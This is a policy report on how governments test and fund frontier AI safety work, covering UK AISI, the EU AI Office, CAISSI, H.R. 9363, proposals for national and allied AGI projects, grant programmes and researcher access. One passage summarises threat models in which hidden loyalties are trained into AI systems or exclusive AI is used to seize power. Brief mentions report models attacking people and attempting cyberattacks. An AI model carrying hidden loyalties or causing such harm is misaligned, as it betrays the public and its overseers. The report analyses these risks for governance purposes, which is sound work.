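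The findings have not yet led to a British law on frontier models. In October, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the government had announced no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Companies therefore still decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release.

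### Would a legal right of access work better?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission's AI Office powers that UK AISI lacks. The office can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. It can also test the model itself and require access to it, including its source code, if the documents are not enough to check whether the developer is obeying the law or if officials are investigating a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

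A company can still release a model in Europe without waiting for the AI Office to test it. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate those models themselves, and officials can step in if they see a problem. The Act also covers only models that a company puts on the EU market. NL Times reports that when Anthropic limited the first Mythos model to selected organisations, members of the European Parliament complained that the exclusion stopped the EU from assessing its own vulnerabilities. A right to inspect models on sale in Europe would probably not have helped them.

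The strength of a legal right to test a company's models depends on how much the company wants to sell in that country, and Britain is a smaller market than the EU. A British access law would also have trouble overriding an order from the US government. In September, though, the White House reportedly made a request rather than an order, and a legal duty to let UK AISI test their models would have given OpenAI and Anthropic a good reason to refuse.

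A committee of British MPs wants to create such a duty. In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory access among ten gaps in the country's safeguards, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee proposed a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and delay or ban a release. UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept.

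Companies may be more open with testers who can't punish them, which is a reason to keep the institute separate from the regulator. Companies have voluntarily given UK AISI models with their filters off, whereas a company under legal compulsion might hand over only the minimum the law requires. But the advantage of separation shrinks if the testers must pass everything they find to the regulator. A law could guarantee a basic level of access and leave companies free to offer more, so that some testing could continue if relations broke down.

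Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for compulsory testing. In September he suggested that companies take in independent evaluators. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Evaluators inside a company could follow a model throughout its development, so the company would have less control over which version outsiders test and when. But if the company chose and paid the evaluators, it could replace a critical one and would keep much of its present power. And if only the United States passed such a law, UK AISI would still need permission to test American models.

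UK AISI can do some of its work without companies' permission. Its testing software, Inspect, is free, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it. UK AISI can also test open-weight models without an agreement. In late 2025 it cited outside estimates that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, open models that far behind could complete tasks only about a third to a half as long as the best closed models could. An institute that could test only open models would therefore be a poor judge of the most dangerous models.

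## Does public funding move power from companies to governments?

A company can shut out a public tester, as Anthropic did to UK AISI in September 2026. The opposite danger is that only the government sees the strongest models, controls the tests and keeps the results secret, which would give it power over companies, rival countries and its own citizens. In the United States, public funding has so far moved little power from companies to the government. But within the government, the White House has taken much of the control over CAISSI, which tests companies' models, from the civilian agency that houses it.

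### Why a capable state could be a danger

Officials who test a model weeks before its release know things about it that competing firms, foreign governments and the public do not. They can also decide what counts as a pass, and could hold up one company's model while letting a favoured rival's go on sale. Such abuses are hard for companies and voters to challenge if the findings and decisions are secret. A company might use a model's undisclosed abilities to make money, but a government could use them to watch its opponents, and it also has police, prosecutors and soldiers.

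The argument also depends on courts, legislatures and the press being too weak to stop officials from doing these things. Where those checks work, a state can learn a great deal about AI without becoming a threat.

Defenders of public testing can reply that if the government stays out, companies keep their power and nobody checks it. Private evaluators cannot provide that check, because companies can limit their access or stop using them, as Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports. A government can make laws that companies must obey, and voters can remove the government.

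The Associated Press compares AI testing to car safety testing. Government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the results and set national standards. Because the results are public, carmakers no longer control what people know about crashes, and officials have no secret knowledge to exploit. A large AI testing agency that had to publish its results would likewise take power from companies without giving officials a monopoly on the facts. If the agency were small and reported privately to the president's staff, companies would be almost as free as before, and those staff would know more than everyone else.

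### CAISSI's first three years

The Biden administration set up the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It continued much of its earlier work, including testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It also published findings, including a comparison of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models with leading American ones, as MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports. Its budget for the 2026 financial year was $10 million, the same as in the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would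 benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, became the centre's director. The White House pushed Burns out after four days. Officials were reportedly concerned about ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon after refusing to loosen its models' restrictions on autonomous weapons. A director might go easy on a former employer, but Burns had already given up Anthropic shares to take the job, and a rule against taking part in decisions about the company could have dealt with much of the remaining conflict. Some officials thought the real cause was the dispute itself, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a story from the Wall Street Journal. If they were right, the government's dispute with one AI company determined who ran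 the agency that tests all of them.

In May, under Burns's successor, Chris Fall, the centre announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements, so five developers were now taking part, all voluntarily. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The White House told the centre to take down the announcement while officials finished an executive order on AI security.

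President Trump signed that order on 2 June. It directs agencies to design a framework in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the order does not authorise compulsory licences or approvals. Later that month, the press reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. The centre continued to test models for the government's own use.

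Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over testing. A White House memo on national security, published at about the same time, mentioned security officials but not the centre in its section on AI threats. OpenAI asked the government to give the centre more money and responsibilities. This support does not prove that the centre was a tough examiner, because the company may have preferred a civilian tester it knew to security officials who might delay a launch.

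The halt seems to have been partial. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, cited a preliminary evaluation by the centre and UK AISI, which found that safeguards did not stop Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, from attempting cyberattacks. He complained that the centre no longer published what it learned about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). A wish to protect American companies would not explain why the centre stopped publishing those findings.

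By October the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent director. Fall had left after a few months. The Associated Press says Fall resigned, while Khanna cites reports that the White House forced Fall out. On 12 October CNA, summarising a report by the news website The Information, said that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads its science and technology office. A senior Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

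These accounts of the new reporting line rest on unnamed officials, and none describes the White House changing a finding. Companies also did not lose much freedom. Testing is still voluntary, and in September Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" without explaining how the government would monitor it. The June export order restricting foreign access to Mythos 5 was a stronger use of state power than anything in the centre's agreements.

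### Would closeness to the White House help?

In explaining the move, a White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to the people who decide AI policy. Others who spoke to the Associated Press argued that working near the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. More prominence could help an agency that officials can leave out of a national security memo.

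The argument about money is weaker, because Congress sets the budget and members of both parties already want to raise it. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Budd, a Republican senator, urged the administration to expand the centre's research, arguing that it helps American developers of models and benchmarks. Kratsios told the House in July that the centre needed resources to recruit experts who could earn far more in industry. The White House can help by asking for more money without having to supervise the centre's staff.

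Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The same reporting line creates both this risk and the risk of an overbearing state. For example, the venture capitalist David Sacks, who sits on Trump's technology advisory council, has warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of models. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice says that treating model safety as a matter of national security favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. By early November the centre had closer ties to the White House, but its budget was still $10 million and it was not publishing its research.

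### What would protect a public tester?

A founding statute sets an agency's purpose in law, so abolishing the agency or changing its mission takes an act of Congress. CAISSI has no such statute, so two administrations could give it three names in three years. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind the main bill on the centre, argues that it is unhealthy for every new administration to create a new agency for the same work.

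A fixed term lets a director publish an unwelcome result without expecting to be dismissed immediately. It works best if the government can dismiss the director only for a stated cause, such as misconduct. But in 2020 the US Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not stop a president from dismissing the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. CAISSI does not regulate anyone, so a court might treat its director differently. Even without full protection, a law could require the president to give Congress written reasons for a dismissal.

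Separate funding means a budget line, ideally set for several years, that the agency's political superiors cannot quietly spend on something else. Charging companies for tests would free the centre from annual budget fights but make it financially dependent on the companies it examines.

**A duty to publish** prevents officials from withholding reports they might prefer to keep private. It needs exceptions for details that would help an attacker. It also needs a deadline, because a report published a year after a model's release is of little use to anyone deciding whether to buy the model.

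The Pentagon's weapons-testing office shows how a government can get around a duty to publish. The law requires the office to put its annual reports online, but the office has moved them behind a login that needs a Defense Department identity card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official justified this by saying that foreign adversaries could use AI to work out American weaknesses from the reports. The Defense Secretary had earlier cut the office's staff by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80%. A duty to publish therefore needs someone who can enforce it and enough staff to write the reports.

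Legislative oversight should provide that enforcement, but it depends on who controls Congress. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote in October that the Commerce Department had not formally answered any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). A member of the minority can ask for documents but cannot issue a subpoena alone. After Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, they promised many more investigations of AI companies and the administration (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A president's own party has less reason to investigate, so a legal duty to report is useful when the same party holds the White House and Congress.

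### Would H.R. 9363 protect CAISSI?

Obernolte and a bipartisan group of co-sponsors introduced H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, on 18 June 2026. It would keep the centre in place for five years and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The table compares the text of the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) with the five conditions.

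| Condition | What H.R. 9363 would do |
|---|---|
| Founding statute | creates the centre in law, but the law expires after five years |
| Fixed term | none; the Commerce Secretary appoints the director through a deputy, with no limits on dismissal |
| Separate funding | authorises $20 million a year, which goes to the Commerce Secretary and which Congress must still approve |
| Duty to publish | none; the director "may" publish evaluations |
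| Legislative oversight | requires an annual report to two committees on budget, goals and AI trends, but not on individual test results |

The bill meets the first condition for a limited time and meets part of the last condition. It would not have prevented Burns's removal, and it would let the director follow an instruction to stop publishing.

Its confidentiality rules could also strengthen companies. The centre could not publish information a company provided for a test without the company's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. These protections may encourage companies to share more, but they would make it harder for governments to use public testing to improve their rules. If a company gave the centre evidence of a dangerous flaw, regulators would have to find the same evidence elsewhere before acting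 on it.

The bill does give the centre some of the prominence that supporters of the White House arrangement want. The director would join any interagency discussions on AI policy that the president's office convened, and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. This would give the centre a say in policy without making its staff answer to the White House for their findings. The centre could also share information with similar institutes abroad, except in countries the law treats as adversaries.

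The centre's budget and staffing remain unsettled. The bill would let it hire 15 technical experts outside normal federal rules and pay them up to about the vice president's salary. Obernolte proposed removing the cap and raising the budget to $100 million, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right figures, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A $100 million budget would be slightly larger than UK AISI's current one. The House Science Committee reports that it adopted amendments on standards for AI agents, on research into how models work and on AI that does AI research. None of the amendments it lists dealt with the director's job security or with publication.

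The committee approved the bill 29–0 on 25 June, but by mid-September neither it nor the other AI bills had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped to combine them into one bill for a vote in December. According to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), House Republicans still aimed in late November to pass the wider package before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and its text included $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029. The original draft of the package would also override some state AI laws, which gives members who support the centre a reason to vote against the package. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends will lapse, and their sponsors would have to start again under Democratic majorities.

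A rival proposal would give the state much more power. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make developers submit powerful models to the National Security Agency, the country's electronic spying agency, before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, extendable by another 30, and companies would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment. If the agency missed the deadline, the company could go ahead, so officials could not block a model by delaying. Because the agency does most of its work in secret, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it treated companies equally.

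### One national project or several companies

A government could go much further than testing and put all frontier AI development into a single project under its control. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought compare one project with several on three grounds. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people across most intellectual work.)

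A merger would end competition between Western companies, which might give developers more time for safety work, but it could also alarm China into speeding up its own efforts. The effect on security is also uncertain, because a single project would have fewer places to defend and more help from the state but would be a more valuable target. The effect on power is clearer, because a single project would be more powerful than any one of several projects and would face no domestic competitor. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralising would be a mistake, mainly for this reason.

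*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, describes the worst outcome. People who seize power have always needed helpers, such as soldiers to hold the streets and officials to run the ministries, and those helpers can refuse. AI that could do their work would remove this check. The paper describes three ways a coup could then happen. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to them instead of to the law. Someone could train hidden loyalties into systems that others then use for government or military work. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI with unmatched abilities in areas such as planning, persuasion and hacking.

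All three are possible in companies and governments, so leaving AI to private firms does not remove the danger. But a single state project would combine exclusive access with control of the armed forces. The report therefore recommends avoiding centralisation unless other risks make it necessary, and building safeguards against a coup into any central project. It also recommends increasing technical expertise in legislatures as well as the executive, and having armed forces buy AI systems from more than one supplier.

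A simple calculation shows what the choice between one project and several depends on. Suppose that each project has a 5% chance of falling under the control of people who would use it to seize power, and that the chances are independent. These numbers are invented. With one project, the risk is 5%. With five, the chance that at least one falls is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

If capturing a single project is enough to take over a country, five projects are more dangerous than one. But if the other projects can expose and resist a captured one, so that plotters need at least three of the five, the risk falls to about 0.1%. Having several projects is safer only if they are close enough in ability to check each other. They must also be independent, and a government able to pressure all five companies at once would undermine that independence.

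### An allied public-private partnership

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, agrees that a national project would seriously concentrate power, but does not want to leave development to companies either. He proposes a partnership of companies and allied governments, led by the United States. The table gives his ranking of the options, where 1 is best.

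| Property | Private | National | US-led allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: widely accepted as fair, with broadly shared benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe: no release before rigorous testing | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Free of harmful races | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unlikely to provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owner to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The ranks are Belfield's judgements, and they don't show how far apart the options are. Adding them up gives the private and national projects 16 points each and the allied project 10, but this gives feasibility the same weight as every other property, even though a plan that cannot happen has no benefits.

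The case for allies rests partly on the cost of frontier training. Belfield expected training to grow until a single run needed tens of millions of chips and hundreds of billions of dollars, which only a few companies and states could afford. He accepts that the proposal would be much less attractive if better algorithms cut the need for compute. Kaplan's figures for Anthropic's 2026 models weaken this part of the case, although competing is still very expensive because of the cost of experiments and serving users.

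Belfield's argument about power does not depend on the size of a training run. In the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, the American government hid the spending from the cabinet, the vice president and Congress, and the public had no chance to debate the project. Belfield argues that several democracies could not keep a huge joint programme that secret, because allies would want a say before they paid, and companies and investors would want clear terms. His closest model is the F-35 fighter jet, for which partner countries joined in three tiers that set their contributions, their access to technology and their place in the queue. He acknowledges that the jet became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

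Belfield's plan would eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. The HHI for frontier development among the participating countries would then reach 10,000, the value for a monopoly, so the partners would have to check each other from inside the project. The Netherlands and Taiwan would have some leverage, because the Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips and Taiwan makes most of the chips. Belfield thinks allies could threaten to build their own project, though he calls this a distant second best, partly because the Asian allies depend on American protection against China. The companies would also want profits, and a badly drafted contract could leave them with both public money and a monopoly.

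An ally's main difficulty is making American promises last. When the White House reportedly asked companies to withhold new models from British testers in September 2026, Britain had to lobby to get the request reversed. Partners in a joint project would need rights that one government could not suspend, such as their own copies of the weights or a vote on each release. Their own copies would protect them best, but each copy would be another target for thieves.

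## Does public money make safety research more independent of AI companies?

Public grants let some safety researchers choose their questions without a company's approval. But the grants are small, companies help fund some of them, and no grant can buy a closed model's weights or usage records. Public money therefore helps theoretical work and research on open models more than independent study of the strongest commercial systems.

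### How companies shape safety research

Companies that sell AI models have an interest in what researchers discover about the models' dangers, and they control much of what those researchers need. They decide who may study their models more closely than an ordinary customer can. They have far more compute than any university, and they offer many of the best-paid jobs in the field. A company can benefit from this control without suppressing findings, for example by hiring someone who was studying an inconvenient risk and giving that person a different project.

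Companies can also keep their own research private. In early 2024 the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional reported that the top developers had already tried most of the ideas academics were testing, often on a larger scale, and that many had become more secretive. Stanford had several hundred H100 chips at the time, while Meta expected to have 350,000 by the end of the year. Money spent on academic research can still be useful when academics unknowingly repeat a company's experiment, because they make the result public.

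Marciniak judges access by whether researchers have enough compute to check claims and identify risks without depending on the firms they are evaluating, and does not argue that they are entitled to unlimited compute.

### How large are the public grants?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. It funds alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 teams had applied, and 60 won grants.

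One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and a Stanford team is testing a training method with more predictable results. Researchers can do most of this work without seeing inside a company's model.

The table lists the main dedicated programmes in Britain and Canada. The figures for UK AISI's smaller schemes come from Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* and the grants directory Granted AI. The Canadian total comes from CIFAR, the research organisation that runs the programme.

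| Programme | Funder | Start | Total | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | ARIA, a British government research agency | 2024 | £59 million | teams in universities and companies |
| Systemic Safety Grants | UK AISI | 2024 | £8.5 million | 20 projects in a first phase of £4 million |
| Challenge Fund | UK AISI | 2025 | £5 million | up to £200,000 per project |
| Alignment Project | UK AISI and partners | 2025 | £27 million | 60 projects, with £50,000 to £1 million each |
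| Canadian AI Safety Institute research programme | Canadian government | by early 2025 | C$27 million | 12 projects in the first year |

These programmes add up to roughly £115 million over several years, but the total is only a rough guide. It includes money from companies and charities, and it counts some grants twice because Canada's programme paid for four projects in the Alignment Project (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Much of the money has only been promised. CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million of its C$27 million in 2025 (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*).

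American spending is harder to add up because much of it is part of general research programmes. In 2023 the NSF announced $10.9 million for a dedicated programme on safe AI systems, with support from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. The White House called for funding similar to Britain's Alignment Project a week before that project launched, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

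Charities and companies spend on a similar or larger scale. Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million in a single call for technical safety research in early 2025, slightly more than the whole Alignment Project. Companies rarely publish their safety budgets, and they can define safety broadly enough to include ordinary security work. Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. If 1% of that went on safety research, Anthropic spent about £90 million, or most of what the five programmes in the table have promised over several years. The real percentage is unknown, so nobody can reliably calculate the public share of safety funding.

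Public programmes can also be short-lived. In February 2026 the British government said that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. The UK AI Security Institute now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A professor who wants to take on a doctoral student for several years cannot rely on a fund like this, and the student may find a job at an AI company more secure.

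Even a public programme without company money may have to change its plans as companies progress. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes an attempt to guarantee mathematically that software and control systems will behave correctly. ARIA had set aside £18 million to adapt AI models for this work. Commercial models then improved so quickly that the programme's leaders expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway (ARIA, 2025). ARIA therefore stopped selecting a team to develop those abilities and put more effort into open-source tools for checking what AI agents produce. This was probably a sensible use of the money, and anyone will be able to use the tools, but the programme now relies on other organisations to build the agents.

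### What companies contribute to public programmes

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund and enough for 12 average-sized grants. Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and Anthropic also contributed, but UK AISI has not published how much they gave. OpenAI said its money would not affect the choice of projects, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*.

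That promise is believable because donors pay into a common pool and UK AISI oversees the selection. Still, Transformer reports that the project's advisory board includes Zico Kolter, who is also on OpenAI's board, and Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero. UK AISI says expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals, and does not mention a role for the advisory board. UK AISI could remove the remaining doubt by publishing who judged the proposals and who stepped aside because of a conflict of interest.

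Nvidia's help is larger. In October 2026 the company pledged $250 million of computing time over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. At $2 per chip-hour, $50 million a year would keep about 2,850 chips running continuously, roughly half as many as Isambard-AI has. Nvidia says that British cloud companies in its partner network will supply the compute, and that most of it will go to the wider research community.

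One named recipient of Nvidia's donation is SOFAIR, a publicly funded laboratory at University College London. Its leader, David Barber, told UKRI that SOFAIR's open-source models would reduce dependence on the few companies that provide models. The donation could help SOFAIR do that, but it could also make the laboratory more dependent on Nvidia, the dominant chipmaker. This may be a good trade for safety research, since Nvidia has less reason than OpenAI or Anthropic to object to damaging findings about one of those companies' models. However, Nvidia would have reason to object to findings that might reduce demand for AI in general.

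### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) says the government will provide £100 million. OpenAI will add £100 million in compute and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. The lab will be an independent non-profit, but the government had not named a director, a site or a start date, according to Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

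A model credit is a prepaid allowance for using a company's models. It cannot pay a biologist or equip a laboratory, and it usually costs the company less than its face value. If the companies spent 40p on running their models for every £1 they charged (an invented figure), £200 million of credits would cost them £80 million, or less if the lab did not use all its credits.

The best reason to accept is that the lab may not be able to buy what the companies are offering. OpenAI's access will come through Rosalind Biodefense, a programme that gives vetted users a restricted model for the life sciences. One early user, CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, is applying the model to an Ebola strain with no licensed vaccine (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*). If the lab refused such help on principle, it might be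 slower to respond to an outbreak. It would also have to use money for staff and equipment to pay for any models it could buy.

The main argument against accepting is that two-thirds of the lab's announced resources would come from two companies that can set conditions on their use. Scientists who build their methods around one company's model may have to redo a lot of work if they lose access to it. The US government could also interrupt access, as UK AISI reportedly found in September 2026. Unless the agreements prevent it, the companies may also be able to see how the lab's researchers use their models, and so learn about the research before it is published.

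How much this matters depends on the work. A company has little reason to interfere with a search for new vaccines, but more reason to care if the lab investigates whether the company's models could help someone make a biological weapon. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*, the uses that OpenAI suggests for Rosalind Biodefense include reviewing literature, designing experiments and running simulations, but not testing the model itself for danger. The lab will also advise Britain's medicines regulator on AI-designed medicines, and that advice could affect its donors' business.

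People also move between government and AI companies. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the prime minister's AI adviser (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). This does not show that he influenced the agreement, but it illustrates why Davies and Vipra want waiting periods before such moves.

UK AISI published its further investigation of Mythos 5's attacks on real people the day before the government announced Anthropic's contribution. This is one small sign that company support does not stop British public bodies from publishing unwelcome findings. But UK AISI is separate from the biosecurity lab, which has not yet had to decide whether to publish anything that would embarrass a donor.

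The government could accept the credits and still limit the lab's dependence on AI companies. It could publish the agreements, guarantee the lab's right to release findings without company approval, and require notice before a company withdraws a model. It could also keep some cash in reserve to pay for a replacement.

### Does funding change what researchers study or find?

There is stronger evidence that resources affect what AI researchers study than that funding biases what they find. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) found that purely academic teams had become less common in research that needs a lot of compute, especially on foundation models. Academics increasingly used open models trained by others. They had less opportunity to examine the systems companies were selling, even if they were as willing as before to criticise those companies.

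Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared large technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's earlier use of research funding to improve its image and influence scientists. They examined AI faculty at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. This does not show that the money changed any results. Companies may choose to fund researchers who already agree with them, which would make the funding look more influential than it is.

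The tobacco comparison is also limited because cigarette companies could not make their main product safe, whereas an AI company can often fix a fault that researchers find and may want them to find it. The company's interests conflict most with the researchers' when fixing the fault would mean delaying a release or abandoning a product.

Comparing studies of the same question with different funders would be a better test. *Latest from the FMF* describes a study that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, chose to fund on whether an AI model helps beginners carry out a laboratory procedure. UK AISI has used public money to study whether a model helps people without a scientific background plan the recovery of a virus. These tasks are too different to compare directly, but several pairs of studies that used the same method could reveal a bias. If company-funded teams kept finding smaller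 risks than publicly funded teams, their funding would be a likely explanation.

UK AISI could also compare funded and unfunded teams, as NSF could with NAIRR's applicants. UK AISI shortlisted 101 proposals for the Alignment Project and funded 60. Following both groups could show whether public money affects what researchers study or how likely they are to join AI companies.

Public funders also have agendas. Canada's programme chose to begin with current and emerging risks rather than the possibility that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's survival (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). CIFAR also presented the programme as a way to give Canadian businesses the confidence to adopt AI. A researcher who suspects that businesses should not adopt a certain kind of system might struggle to interest either the government or AI companies. Several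 funders with different priorities would give that researcher a better chance of support than one large public fund.

### Access that a grant cannot buy

Some safety questions need only an ordinary paid account. Others need material that the developer may refuse to share at any price.

| Question | What researchers need | Who can provide it |
|---|---|---|
| How does a model respond to dangerous requests? | hosted access | any provider, if its terms allow the research |
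| What can it do without its safeguards? | a version with the filters off | the developer, for a closed model |
| What happens inside it when it answers? | weights, or a tool that records the model's internal calculations | anyone for open-weight models, otherwise the developer |
| When did a fault first appear? | checkpoints, which are copies saved during training | the developer; a few open projects publish them |
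| What in its training caused the fault? | training data and the scores that rewarded its behaviour | the developer; a few open projects publish some of this |
| How often does it misbehave in normal use? | records of real conversations and actions | the company that runs the model |

Besides watching a model's behaviour, researchers who have its weights can change a particular internal calculation and see whether the answer changes, which helps to show what caused the answer. They can also train the model a little further to check whether it has an ability that it did not display in ordinary tests. In 2025 City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported that a lack of access to weights and training data had limited even the British government's tests.

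Checkpoints let researchers trace a fault to the stage of training where it began. Pythia's developers published 154 checkpoints for each model in the open family, which academics can train on small machines, to support this kind of work. But Pythia models are far smaller than frontier models, and some faults may begin in later kinds of training that Pythia never had.

Records of use are especially valuable for rare problems. Suppose that a model does something dangerous in one session out of every million. A team would have to run *n* sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, where

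1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ = 0.95, so *n* ≈ 3 million.

Running three million test sessions to look for a problem would cost £1.5 million at 50p each, more than the largest Alignment Project grant. A company with hundreds of millions of real sessions could look for the same problem in records it already has. Those records would also show how the model behaves with customers, who may do things no researcher thought to test.

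Companies have some good reasons to refuse access. Copies of the weights could be stolen, and conversations contain private information. As a compromise, researchers can write the analysis and the company can run it and return only the results. This protects the weights and users' privacy, but the researchers have to trust that the company used the right model and left nothing out.

Governments could ask for this kind of access when they negotiate with companies. The announcement of the biosecurity lab promises credits and access to models but does not mention weights, checkpoints or records of use. Checkpoints from a model that Anthropic or OpenAI no longer sells might help safety researchers more than another few million pounds of credits, and would probably reveal less about the company's current methods than checkpoints from its latest model.

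## Do these bodies give the public a say over frontier AI?

Publicly funded AI bodies give the public some information about frontier models but almost no influence over them. Elected politicians can question the ministers in charge, but no safety institute appears to have asked a citizens' assembly what to test or how much risk to accept. AI companies ran the best-known experiments in public input and were free to ignore the results.

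### Participation and power

Officials can involve people in a decision without giving them any power over it. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power they gave residents, using American programmes that promised poor people a part in rebuilding their neighbourhoods. On the two lowest rungs (manipulation and therapy), officials use meetings to win people's support or correct their attitudes. On the next three (informing, consultation and placation), people hear about a plan, comment on it or join an advisory board, but officials still decide. Residents gain real power only on the top three. In a partnership they negotiate with officials, with delegated power they hold most of the seats, and under citizen control they run the programme.

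Consultation can still change a decision. In Denver, planners wanted to offer consumer education because local shops overcharged. Residents explained that the shops also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit services instead. But this worked only because the planners were willing to listen. At a meeting in New Haven, officials asked a mostly hostile crowd to raise their hands for or against each part of a plan that residents had not helped to write.

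Arnstein's ladder measures power over a decision before officials make it. The public can also hold them to account afterwards, usually through a legislature that can demand explanations, cut a budget or change the law.

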